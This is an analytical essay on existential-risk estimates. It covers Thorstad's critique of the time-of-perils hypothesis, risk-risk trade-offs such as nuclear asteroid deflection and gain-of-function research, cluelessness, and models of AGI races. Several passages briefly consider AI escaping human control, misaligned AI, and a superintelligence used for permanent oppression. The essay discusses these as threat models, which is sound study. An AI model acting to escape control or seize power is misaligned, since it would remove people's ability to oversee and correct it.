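Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only the weekend, it makes sense to give up a lot to survive it. If it lasts all year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

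The later risk also has to be extremely low. With two dangerous centuries at 20% risk each, the gain is 160v if the risk then falls to 0.01%, but only 1.6v if it falls to 1%.

### Will the danger pass?

Sagan and Ord both hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad objects that they give few details of how wisdom would reduce the risk so much. More international unity, for example, could make governments care about everyone on Earth instead of only their own citizens. But China and India each have more than 15% of the world's population, so unity would multiply the stakes for their governments by less than seven. Even for the United States, with about 4%, the factor would be about 25. A fall in risk from 20% to 0.01% is a reduction by a factor of 2,000, which is far larger than either.

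Another hope is that richer societies will spend more on safety, as they do in a growth model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but doubts that governments will spend as much as they should. More research may not help either if safety technologies bring new risks. For example, a device that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it.

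Settling other planets would protect humanity from natural disasters, but by Ord's estimates those disasters make up less than a thousandth of the total risk. A misaligned AI or an engineered pathogen could probably reach Mars too. One commenter replies that a Martian colony would have airlocks and close monitoring, so a pandemic would have much more difficulty spreading there. Colonies around distant stars would offer better protection, but humanity may need many millennia to build them.

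Shulman is more optimistic. In a comment quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Time of perils*, he argues that the risk will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. He expects cheap detection and sterilisation to stop biological threats, aligned AI to block misaligned AI, and AI police systems to enforce bans on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

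The most important disagreement is probably about the role of AI. Thorstad set it aside in the paper because he thought it raised too many questions to settle there. Larks, a reader of Harris's *Summary* (2023) of the paper, complained that Thorstad had left out the main reason people believe in the time of perils. Another reader, titotal, replied that the idea of a godlike AI that fixes everything forever is unproven, and that a paper should be about one thing.

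Existential risk could fall permanently because superintelligence may be largely a transition risk. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, suggests that a benign superintelligence with a permanent advantage over its competitors could also suppress the other existential risks. Wei Dai, another of Harris's readers, adds that discoveries will eventually run out. A civilisation that already knew every dangerous technology could build defences without worrying about surprises, so Wei Dai finds it hard to see what would keep the risk at 10% a century, except a threat with no affordable defence. Wei Dai puts the probability of such a threat at perhaps 20%.

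However, aligning AI may not be a one-time problem. Gerald Monroe, a software engineer who works in AI, thinks the risk of AI escaping control will recur in every century in which humans are much less capable than their machines. A system powerful enough to prevent every catastrophe might also let whoever controls it oppress everyone else permanently. So people have to align the first superintelligence and use it well, and the protection it provides has to last.

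A commenter in Mathers (2025), *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, asks why longtermists who work on AI safety don't give their money to malaria charities if they are so pessimistic about alignment. Their position is consistent if they think that AI is very dangerous this century but that success would make later centuries safe. It is harder to defend if they are pessimistic because they think their work barely reduces the risk.

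### How likely does the fall have to be?

Even people who doubt the hypothesis may have to take it into account. Suppose the time of perils ends after this century with probability p, and otherwise the risk stays at r forever. Averaging the two gains yields

gain = f × v × (1 − p + p × r/r_low).

For any p above zero, the project's gain rises with the current risk, r. Suppose p is 1% and r_low is 0.01%. A project that removes a tenth of this century's risk then gains about 2.1v if the current risk is 20%, and 0.2v if it is 1%. Without the hypothesis, it would gain 0.1v in both cases. At a current risk of 20%, the hypothesis contributes more than half of the gain once p exceeds about 0.05%.

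The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argues that showing the hypothesis is unlikely isn't enough to rule out high stakes, because even a 1% chance of an enormous future may be worth more than everything else in the expected value calculation. For the same reason, someone unsure about the long-run risk should average the values of the possible futures, not the risks. If the risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.01% a century, the future is worth about 5,000v on average, while a constant risk of 10%, roughly the average of the two, would make it worth only 9v.

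Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, replies that giving the hypothesis a 1% probability requires an argument. The hypothesis combines four claims: the risk is now 10% to 20% a century, it will fall within a few centuries, it will fall by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000, and it will stay low for a million years or more without exception. Thorstad doesn't think it obvious that their combined probability is near 1%, or even one in 100,000. People can invent endless stories about the distant future, and most must have tiny probabilities because they contradict one another.

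Yetter-Chappell answers that he used 1% to illustrate how expected value works, and that this hypothesis is far more credible than an arbitrary story. That seems right, since people want to survive and will presumably try to reduce the risk. But wanting to survive doesn't guarantee a million years without a lapse. *Extinction risk and longtermism* gives a 5% or 10% chance that something will ensure humanity's long-term survival, but this is a personal judgment, as any such figure must be for now.

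### Three mistakes in earlier estimates

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad applies similar reasoning to published calculations. The first mistake is to focus on cumulative risk, the chance of a catastrophe at some point over a very long period, instead of the risk in each century. The philosopher Nick Bostrom assumed that Earth could support 10^16 future lives over a billion years. On that basis, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Thorstad objects that a constant risk would have to be below about two in a million per century for humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving a billion years.

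Ord replied in the forum discussion of *Three mistakes* that Bostrom's project only has to help humanity survive until the risk falls that far for other reasons, if there is some chance that it will. Ord considers such low risks possible because the nautilus family has survived for about 500 million years. Ord and *Three mistakes* again disagree about how likely the risk is to fall.

The second mistake is to ignore background risk, the danger from everything a project does not address. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated how cost-effective it would be to spend $250 billion to reduce biological extinction risk by 1%. They assumed that 10 billion people would live on Earth for the next million years if no such catastrophe happened. The table shows how Thorstad's corrections change the cost of saving a year of life in the most favourable of their three models.

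| Calculation | Biological risk of 2% a century | Biological risk of 0.5% a century |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | $0.125 | $0.50 |
| Total existential risk of 20% a century | $50 | $200 |
| Same, but the project reduces only this century's risk | $250 | $1,000 |

Thorstad gives $5 as the upper end of the original range, but the inputs in his table yield $0.50. Together, the two corrections make saving a year of life 2,000 times as expensive, which raises the cost above the roughly $100 that Thorstad takes as a benchmark for the best global health charities. If the total risk is 1% a century instead of 20%, the corrected cost at a biological risk of 0.5% is $50, which is below the benchmark.

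Ord accepts that a permanently high risk would reduce the value of prevention from "overwhelming" to "just 'large'", and says he made much the same point in *The Precipice*. But he thinks assuming that the risk stays high is more contentious than assuming that humanity lasts as long as a typical species. Even a 1 in 400 chance of lasting as long as the nautilus would add more to humanity's expected lifespan than the million years in the original estimate.

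The third mistake is to assume that the population will be as large as the available resources can support. The longtermist William MacAskill has imagined 50 quadrillion future people on Earth. The demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project only 20 to 30 billion future births if fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman, even without a catastrophe. MacAskill's figure is about two million times larger. Under the lower projection, preventing extinction would save only about four times as many lives as there are people alive today. A war or famine in the coming decades might eliminate a hundredth to a tenth as many future lives as extinction would.

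Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Mathers, argues that low fertility will not last, because groups that have more children will make up a growing share of the population. He also thinks people may create vast numbers of digital minds. Thorstad answers the first point by noting that fertility is falling in the most fertile groups too, and that children often don't share their parents' views on family size. He accepts that digital minds would make a difference, since people could program them to multiply.

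### Is enough value left?

Longtermists often reply that their case still holds after all these corrections. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, begins with an estimate of 10^52 possible future people and gives it a 0.01% chance of being right. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in 10^20 would then save 10^28 lives in expectation. Even if Thorstad's arguments reduce that number a hundredfold, it is still far more lives than any short-term cause could save.

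Thorstad answers that the corrections compound. He describes critics who concede a factor of 10^8 over population and a factor of 10^9 over the time of perils, each time concluding that longtermism survives. Together, these concessions would reduce the 10^28 lives to 10^11, still a great many. But they would reduce the 10^16 future lives in Bostrom's estimate for Earth to a tenth of one life. The critics' reply therefore works only for people willing to base decisions on tiny chances of the very largest futures.

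However, existential risk work may be able to compete with short-term causes even without such futures. In the simple model with a constant risk of 20% and 10 billion people in each century, removing one basis point of this century's risk gains 0.0005v, or 500 million years of life. At $100 per year, that is worth $50 billion, over ten times the $4 billion that matches global health when only present lives count. NunoSempere's median price for AI safety research was $26.7 million per basis point, and even his upper limit was $3.2 billion. If those prices are roughly right, existential risk work is much more cost-effective than global health even without a time of perils. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's programme is less cost-effective than global health because it costs at least $125 billion per basis point.

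### Which budgets depend on this?

Thorstad's argument hardly affects budgets based on present lives, such as Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion programme and Jones's main results. People alive today will live for decades, so the risk in later centuries barely changes what they stand to lose. Thorstad accepts that some projects may be worth funding for their sake.

A higher existential risk can greatly reduce budgets that count the distant future, because it lowers the expected number of future lives. The calculation that justified spending up to $750 trillion a year on asteroid defence assumed 3 quadrillion lives. With 10 billion lives a century and a constant existential risk of 20% per century, the expected number of future lives is only about 40 billion, and the same calculation would justify about $10 billion a year. At a constant risk of 1%, it would justify about $250 billion a year.

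## When do risk estimates decide whether an intervention helps or harms?

Some interventions lower one risk but raise another, which is called a risk-risk trade-off. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) gives several examples in a summary of his *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection* (2019). Nuclear power can slow climate change but increase the risk of nuclear war. Geoengineering in the stratosphere might reduce the danger from climate change, or increase it if the scheme fails. A world government might improve international cooperation or become a repressive dictatorship. Such an intervention helps only if it lowers one risk by more than it raises the other.

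### The break-even ratio

Suppose an action removes a fraction a of one risk, R₁, and adds a fraction b to another risk, R₂. If the two catastrophes are equally bad and the risks simply add up,

change in total risk = b × R₂ − a × R₁.

The action helps if the result is negative, which happens when

R₂/R₁ < a/b.

The right-hand side is the break-even ratio. In an invented example, an action removes 5% of the first risk and adds 10% to the second. Its break-even ratio is 0.5, so it helps only if the second risk is less than half the first. If the first risk is 10%, the action always removes 0.5 percentage points of it, and the result depends on the second risk:

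| Second risk | Added to the second risk | Change in total risk | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.3 points | −0.2 points | Helps |
| 5% | 0.5 points | 0 | Breaks even |
| 6% | 0.6 points | +0.1 points | Harms |

Adding the risks ignores the chance that both happen, but the error is small here. If the risks are independent, the action breaks even at a second risk of about 5.2% instead of 5%.

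A forecaster who overestimates both risks by a factor of two will still judge correctly whether an intervention helps or harms, because the ratio between the risks stays the same. The same mistake would double the spending limit for a programme that removes a fixed fraction of a risk.

If one catastrophe is worse than the other, each risk also has to be multiplied by the harm that catastrophe would do. If the second catastrophe in the example were only half as bad, the action would break even at a second risk of 10%. So people can agree on every probability and still disagree about whether an action helps or harms. Ord expects that humanity would recover from most nuclear wars. If he is right, an action that makes nuclear war more likely will worry someone who cares only about humanity's long-term potential much less than it worries someone who is counting deaths.

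### What does a wrong estimate cost?

If a government thinks a programme reduces risk by twice as much as it really does, the most it is willing to pay will be double what it should be. It may waste a lot of money, but the programme still makes the world safer. In a risk-risk trade-off, a wrong estimate either makes no difference to the decision or reverses it. The table shows this for the invented example.

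| Estimated second risk | True second risk | Decision | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | Act | Risk falls by 0.1 points |
| 3% | 6% | Act | Risk rises by 0.1 points |
| 4.9% | 5.1% | Act | Risk rises by 0.01 points |
| 6% | 3% | Do nothing | The world misses a fall of 0.2 points |

The fourfold error in the first row does no damage, but the twofold error in the second row means that an intervention expected to help does harm instead. An error that crosses the break-even point matters little if the true value is only just past it, as in the third row. The worst errors occur when the true value is far past the break-even point on the opposite side from the estimate.

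Funding makes this kind of error worse, because a funder who believes the action removes 0.2 points of risk will probably want to expand it. If the second risk is actually 6%, the expansion adds still more risk.

Errors about the action's effects are just as serious. If it adds 20% to the second risk instead of 10%, it breaks even when that risk is 2.5%, so it does harm even at 3%.

### Nuclear explosives against asteroids

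If an asteroid were on course to hit Earth, one way to deflect it would be to set off a nuclear explosive near it. In *Should Nuclear Devices Be Used to Stop Asteroids?* (2015), Baum quoted a study that found such explosions 10 to 100 times more effective than the non-nuclear methods it examined. He thought that a stockpile kept only for this purpose deserved serious consideration, and his initial view was that it shouldn't interfere with disarmament.

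Baum was more doubtful when he studied the question in detail in 2019. He argues that if other methods are available, nuclear explosives may be needed only for the largest asteroids and those that arrive with the least warning. Such collisions are very rare and very severe. He weighs this benefit against the possible effects on disarmament and the chance that someone would use the explosives as weapons.

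It isn't clear whether those effects would raise or lower the risk of conflict. Nuclear weapons make major wars more destructive, but they may also make them less likely by deterring attacks. Baum can't quantify the overall effect with any confidence, but he judges, with low confidence, that nuclear deflection would tend to increase total risk.

Whether using nuclear weapons to deflect asteroids helps or harms depends on very small changes in nuclear risk, because Ord's estimate of existential risk is a thousand times higher for nuclear war than for asteroids. Even if deflection eliminated the asteroid risk, it would do net harm if it raised the nuclear risk by more than a thousandth of its current level, which is too small a change for anyone to measure. Equally, if the programme strengthened deterrence slightly, that could easily reduce existential risk by more than the protection from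 asteroids would.

In a later paper, *Accounting for Violent Conflict Risk in Planetary Defense Decisions* (2021), Baum argues that a conflict between deflection and disarmament would matter only in future decades, if countries have far fewer nuclear weapons by then. A deflection programme could also violate treaties and weaken the taboo against nuclear weapons.

The same paper also covers the danger that a country mistakes an asteroid impact for an attack and retaliates. Baum lists seven past events that could have led to this, including a 2018 collision that released 173 kilotons of energy above the Bering Sea. Warning military and political leaders about incoming objects would make such a mistake less likely. This would lower the risk of nuclear war without making asteroids more dangerous, so the warnings help however large either risk is.

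Deflection technology might also let someone steer an asteroid towards Earth, as Sagan feared. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, argues against this concern in *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* (2024), and 80,000 Hours revised its profile on space governance in response. Ord notes that nuclear explosions are too imprecise to aim an asteroid at a particular country, so nuclear deflection may be one of the methods least open to this misuse, even though it raises the most concern about nuclear weapons.

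### Research on dangerous pathogens

In gain-of-function research, scientists make pathogens more contagious or more deadly, usually to learn how to prevent or control pandemics. In 2012 teams led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka published experiments in which they had created strains of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters expected the results to help scientists develop vaccines and recognise dangerous strains in nature. Critics feared that such a strain could escape from a laboratory and start a pandemic. In 2014 the US government paused funding for such experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS.

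*Gain-of-Function Research* (Selgelid, 2016) reviewed the debate for the US National Institutes of Health. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby had estimated from records of laboratory infections that one laboratory has a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per year of causing a pandemic that kills between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. That comes to between 200 and 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory each year. (The summary that Selgelid quotes starts the range at 2,000, but the lowest inputs yield 200.) From a second set of records, they estimated the chance of causing such a pandemic at 0.05% to 0.6% per worker per year.

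Fouchier started from that second set, allowed for the special precautions in his own work, and concluded that a pandemic would occur once every 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby dispute this figure. Their lowest estimate implies one pandemic every 10,000 years per laboratory, over three million times as often. Even if Fouchier's figure is right for his laboratory, others may do similar work less safely.

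The US government commissioned a fuller assessment from the firm Gryphon Scientific, which put the yearly chance of a pandemic from an accident in American research at 0.002% to 0.1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie extend this estimate to the whole world in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017). They double it to include deliberate misuse, then multiply it by four, assuming the United States does a quarter of the research, to get 0.016% to 0.8% a year.

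There are no matching figures for the benefits. According to Selgelid, Gryphon's managing director said in 2015 that the firm would assess them only qualitatively because it lacked the data. But we can work out how large the benefits would need to be. Suppose that the yearly risk of a natural pandemic as bad as COVID-19 is 1%, as before, and that laboratory pandemics would be equally bad. Research that adds a 0.016% yearly risk of a laboratory pandemic then breaks even if it prevents 1.6% of natural ones, while research that adds 0.8% has to prevent 80%. Preventing 1.6% seems possible and preventing 80% does not, so the range of estimates is too wide to show whether the research helps or harms.

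Critics doubt that the research has large benefits. They argue that natural strains may differ from the laboratory ones, that surveillance is too weak to catch an outbreak early, and that companies are unlikely to stockpile a vaccine before the strain appears. They add that a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall reply that this would make the research less dangerous as well as less useful. An equal reduction in both would not change whether the research helps or harms overall.

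Lipsitch and Alison Galvani add that the ferret experiments should be compared with safer research rather than with no research. Even if the experiments prevented slightly more pandemics than they caused, they would still be a bad choice if safer studies could provide the same protection.

### Does faster science do more good than harm?

The same method can be applied to scientific progress in general, which makes people healthier and richer but may also help terrorists design deadly viruses. Matt Clancy of Open Philanthropy compares these effects in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023, revised 2024).

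Clancy imagines a parent who can delay science by a year. Without the delay, the parent's child spends an extra year in a dangerous period when engineered viruses add d to everyone's yearly chance of death. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so the parent stands to lose two lives. If each life has a value of U, the expected loss is 2dU. On the other side, a year of science raises the value of the grandchild's life by about 0.125% through higher income and 0.261% through better health. The parent is indifferent when

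2d = 0.125% + 0.261%, so d is about 0.19%.

Clancy's preferred full model has a lower break-even point of 0.12%. He compares it with the values of d implied by predictions from the 2022 exercise, which are 0.002% for the superforecasters and 0.04% for the experts. The experts' estimate is about 20 times the superforecasters', but both are well below the break-even point, so on either estimate faster science does more good than harm.

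The answer may change once Clancy includes the chance that engineered viruses end civilisation. Here the experts' yearly estimate is about 140 times the superforecasters'. On the experts' figures, in one version of the model, faster science is harmful if the future is worth more than 100 years of current welfare. That is not a demanding condition, since even Thorstad's simple model with a 20% risk every century makes the future worth about 400 years. On the superforecasters' figures, the future would have to be worth vastly more. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. (There were only 14 biosecurity experts.)

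### Has AI safety work made AI more dangerous?

NunoSempere's estimate of how much the AI safety community has reduced existential risk leaves out any harm the community has done. By warning that AI could become extremely powerful, the community may have encouraged people to invest in it for private gain. NunoSempere notes that the rationality community, a movement interested in better reasoning, was involved in creating DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these companies' success attracted less scrupulous imitators.

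Safety work that removed 0.4 percentage points of risk, for example, did net harm if the attention it attracted added more than that. At the bottom of NunoSempere's range, adding just over 0.01 points would be enough to cause net harm. NunoSempere doesn't estimate how much risk the attention added.

One reply is that AI is already so well known that more safety work will hardly draw more attention to it. This seems right, since AI investment is about 1% of US GDP. A donor deciding on a grant today needs to know only the effect of that grant, which could be good even if the field's effect so far has been bad. But the reply doesn't address safety research that could speed up AI development by making AI systems more useful.

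NunoSempere also suggests funding work with little potential for harm, such as interpretability, the study of how AI systems work internally. But that wouldn't stop safety work from attracting attention to AI. Another option is to accept that some grants may do harm and include that possibility in their expected value.

### Arguments that keep reversing the answer

The break-even formula is only useful if we know which risks an action affects. In his 2014 talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom discusses what can happen when we overlook one. A crucial consideration is an idea or argument that would overturn our earlier conclusions about what to do. Bostrom compares discovering one to a hiker carefully working out a route and then finding that the compass is broken.

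Several such considerations in a row can reverse the answer again and again. Bostrom's example is whether to fund nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at a tiny scale:

| Consideration | What it favours |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology could improve medicine, manufacturing and energy | Funding |
| It could lead to new weapons of mass destruction | No funding |
| If responsible people don't develop it, irresponsible people will | Funding |
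| Responsible people are already ahead, and more money leaves less time to prepare | No funding |
| Serious preparation starts only with a large project, which will take longer if it starts early | Funding |
| Superintelligence could remove the danger if it arrives first | No funding |
| Opposing the funding would alienate scientists whose help is needed | Not opposing it |

It can be unclear whether even a small improvement helps or harms overall. Bostrom imagines a secretary who sets up a mailing list for Oxford's computer science department. The list makes everyone's work slightly easier, but its main effect on the world might be to bring dangerous AI a little closer.

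In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves separates harmless ignorance of this kind, which she calls simple cluelessness, from the serious sort. A driver who delays traffic for a minute may change which children are conceived, and one of them might grow up to be a tyrant. But the driver has no reason to think a tyrant is more likely with the delay than without it, so the expected effects are the same either way and the driver can ignore them.

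Complex cluelessness is harder to dismiss. It arises when there are good reasons to expect an action's indirect effects to be much better than the alternative's, good reasons to expect them to be much worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other (*Summary of Cluelessness by Hilary Greaves*). For example, malaria nets save children and so affect population size, which could have good or bad effects larger than the direct benefit. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (Yim, 2019) rejects Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cluelessness and concludes that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

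Mogensen (2019) argues in *Maximal cluelessness* that such mixed evidence doesn't support a single precise probability. A reasonable person might instead accept a set of probability estimates and follow the maximality rule, preferring one action to another only if it has a higher expected value on all of them. By this rule, someone who wants to do the most good need not prefer malaria nets to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which pays for treats for seriously ill children. Nets save a life for about $4,500 and an average wish costs $7,500, but either donation might slightly change the risk of extinction, and that could matter far more than the direct benefit.

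The table applies three rules to the invented example, for someone who thinks the second risk could be either 3% or 6%.

| Rule | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Use a single estimate, here the average of 4.5% | Total risk falls by 0.05 points | Act |
| Maximality | Total risk falls by 0.2 points at 3% and rises by 0.1 at 6% | Either choice is allowed |
| Minimise the worst case | At 6%, total risk is 16.1% with the action and 16% without | Do nothing |

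The standard reply to cluelessness is to settle on one estimate and act on it, as in the first row. Mogensen calls this naive because it hides how little we know. He also rejects the worst-case rule as far too pessimistic. The maximality rule can let people turn down a certain gain. Mogensen discusses two bets, one of which pays $15 if some claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, while the other does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a $5 gain, but the rule lets someone very unsure about the claim refuse each in turn.

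Mogensen claims only that we can't rule out the maximality rule. He is inclined to believe that effective altruists' usual rankings of causes are right, but he doesn't know how to defend them without understating the uncertainty. Greaves has recommended projects that aim at the long-term future from the start, but Mogensen is sceptical of these too, because nobody can observe whether they achieve their ultimate aims.

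### When is an action robustly good?

An action is robustly good if it lowers total risk on every credible estimate. The simplest case is an action with no downside, which is good whatever the size of the risk, as Baum points out in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020). An action with a downside can also be robustly good if even the most pessimistic credible estimate is on the favourable side of the break-even point, as in Clancy's comparison when he leaves out the collapse of civilisation.

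Making an action safer may be easier than improving the estimates. If the action in the invented example added only 1% to the second risk instead of 10%, it would help as long as the second risk was below 50%. The decision would then be the same whether that risk was 3% or 6%.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) applies the idea of robustness to AI. It argues that speeding up AI so that superintelligence arrives before other dangerous technologies is not robustly positive, because this could well do more harm than good. It considers safety research probably robustly positive because it is unlikely to backfire. The paper also recommends raising awareness of existential risk, especially among important decision-makers. This recommendation is less secure, because NunoSempere thinks safety work may have done harm by attracting attention.

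Bostrom thinks international peace and cooperation are probably good, as is faster progress on controlling AI. He finds it very hard to tell whether economic growth is good or bad overall. Even preventing smaller catastrophes is not obviously good for humanity's long-term survival, since a small disaster might lead people to adopt better safeguards against a large one.

An undiscovered argument could still overturn any of these judgments, so Bostrom advises against hasty action, particularly if it is irrevocable, and recommends more research into what people may have missed. He also suggests changing plans less than a new argument seems to justify, because another argument may soon support the opposite change.

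## Should a careful developer race to build AGI first?

A company that takes safety seriously may expect others to build AGI whatever it does. Racing to build AGI first may keep it from someone who would misuse it, but leaves the company less time for safety work. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described this dilemma in a January 2026 essay. According to Semafor, he argued that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

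### The race test

Let a be the risk of an accidental catastrophe, which nobody intends. Let u be the risk of unwelcome use, in which whoever controls AGI deliberately uses it for ends that would be catastrophic for others. Nobody can use AGI in this way after losing control of it, so u applies only if there has been no accident. The chance of avoiding both catastrophes is

chance of a good outcome = (1 − a)(1 − u).

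Racing helps only if it raises this product.

The value of u is an average that depends on who is likely to win. Suppose the risk of unwelcome use is 2% if the careful developer wins and 30% if its rival does. Racing lifts the careful developer's chance of winning from 50% to 70%, and the accident risk without racing is 10%. (All these numbers are invented, as are those in the variations below.)

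| | Without racing | With racing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the careful developer wins | 50% | 70% |
| Average risk of unwelcome use | 16% | 10.4% |
| Accident risk | 10% | a |
| Chance of a good outcome | 75.6% | (1 − a) × 89.6% |

Racing and not racing are equally good when (1 − a) × 89.6% = 75.6%, where a is the accident risk if the developer races. This gives a = 15.6%. The developer should therefore race if doing so would raise the accident risk to 14%, but not if it would raise it to 18%.

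Racing shifts 20 percentage points of the probability of winning from a developer with a 30% risk of unwelcome use to one with a 2% risk, which removes 0.2 × 28 = 5.6 percentage points of risk. The accident risk can therefore rise by about 5.6 percentage points before racing increases the total risk. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Racing helps if the accident risk stays below |
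|---|---|
| None | 15.6% |
| The rival's risk of unwelcome use is 60% | 23.0% |
| The rival's risk of unwelcome use is 10% | 11.5% |
| The careful developer's own risk is 10% | 14.3% |
| Racing lifts the chance of winning only to 55% | 11.5% |

The initial accident risk matters more if racing multiplies it. If racing raises that risk by 50%, racing helps only when the initial risk is below about 11%, so a developer with an initial risk of 10% should race but one with an initial risk of 20% should not.

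The benefit of racing also depends on whose chances the careful developer reduces. Suppose it has a 30% chance of winning, another well-meaning company has 50% and a dangerous rival has 20%, and the risk of unwelcome use if each wins is 2%, 5% and 30%, respectively. Racing raises the careful developer's chance by 15 points, but 13 of them come from the other well-meaning company. The average risk of unwelcome use then falls by only about one point, so racing is harmful if it raises the accident risk from 10% to 11%. The possibility that a dictator will win therefore doesn't justify much extra danger for a company that races mainly against others like itself.

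Few published estimates separate the risk of losing control of AGI from the other existential risks it creates. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* (2023) puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control at 5.7% if AGI arrives by 2070, and the chance from other AGI-related causes at 6.0%. If racing removed a third of that 6.0%, the loss-of-control risk could rise from 5.7% to about 7.7% before racing increased the total risk. But the 6.0% also includes nuclear wars and engineered pandemics that AI makes more likely, and a careful winner might not be able to prevent those.

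### A rival who is more accident-prone

Someone who isn't worried about unwelcome use can still have a reason to race, if the rival is more likely to lose control of its AGI. The test then needs a separate accident risk for each possible winner:

chance of a good outcome = p(1 − a₁)(1 − u₁) + (1 − p)(1 − a₂)(1 − u₂).

Here p is the careful developer's chance of winning, a₁ and u₁ are the risks if it wins, and a₂ and u₂ are the risks if the rival wins. Suppose neither would misuse AGI, and the accident risk without a race is 10% for the careful developer and 30% for the rival. If p is 50%, the chance of a good outcome without a race is 80%. If racing again raises p to 70%, racing helps as long as the careful developer's accident risk stays below 15.7%. With the earlier risks of unwelcome use added back, the limit is 21.4%.

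These limits hold only if the rival takes no extra risks in response. If the race raises the rival's accident risk from 30% to 40%, the limit without unwelcome use falls from 15.7% to 11.4%. The argument also depends on the careful developer being right that it is more careful than its rival, and the rival may well believe the opposite.

### Why can racing leave both sides worse off?

Now suppose that two developers, rather than one, are deciding whether to race. Each thinks the risk of unwelcome use is 2% if it wins and 30% if the other does. If both race, each has the same 50% chance of winning as if neither had raced, but the risk of an accident is higher.

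The table shows one developer's estimate of the chance of a good outcome under three invented assumptions about how much racing adds to a 10% accident risk.

| | Small effect | Medium effect | Large effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident risk if one races | 13% | 16% | 16% |
| Accident risk if both race | 16% | 20% | 25% |
| Good outcome if neither races | 75.6% | 75.6% | 75.6% |
| If only this developer races | 78.0% | 75.3% | 75.3% |
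| If only the rival races | 68.2% | 65.9% | 65.9% |
| If both race | 70.6% | 67.2% | 63.0% |

If the effect is small, each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 70.6% instead of the 75.6% they would get if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the effect is medium, each prefers to hold back if the other does but to race if the other races, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. If the effect is large, neither should race, even if the other does.

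Both developers could be wrong to distrust each other. If each would use AGI well, racing gains the world nothing, but their distrust still gives them the same incentives to race.

### More teams, more enmity, more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

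A team's own success is worth 1 to it, and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In the race test example, a rival's victory has a 70% chance of avoiding unwelcome use and the developer's own victory has a 98% chance, so the enmity is 1 − 0.70/0.98, or about 0.29.

The simplest case is the one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, so the gain is εse/μ. The cost is ε/n, because the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n and now runs more risk when it does. The two are equal when

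s = μ/(en).

So teams take fewer precautions when there are more of them or when they like each other less. They take more precautions when μ is large, because cutting safety then does less to make up for a lack of capability. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with μ set to 2.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
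|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information about teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A leading team that sees a rival close behind cuts its safety to stay ahead, whereas a team without this information has no particular reason to think the race is close. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams, capped at full safety, so a large enough lead removes the danger.

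But knowing a rival's capability can lower the risk. If μ is 1 and two teams have an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when each also knows the other's. Extra teams can also lower the risk slightly when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams cut safety in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

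The model leaves out time, so developers can't respond when a rival slows down. It also treats safety only as a handicap, although more reliable systems may sell better.

### Races for wealth and market share

Jones's work on AI and economic growth models a single decision-maker weighing the benefits of AI against the risk of extinction. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026) adds a second team and borrows the rules of the race from Armstrong and colleagues. In Currie's model, each unit of AI use adds 10% to growth and 1% to existential risk, and the loser receives only part of the winner's consumption.

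If the loser's share is 70%, one planner acting for everyone would stop after 40 units, when consumption had grown 55-fold and the chance of survival was about 67%. In a fairly close race, the leader must continue to about 139 units before the follower gives up. By then consumption has grown a million-fold, but the chance of survival is only about 25%. (Currie misprints the two chances as 0.67% and 0.25%.) Doubling the leader's advantage would restore the planner's choice.

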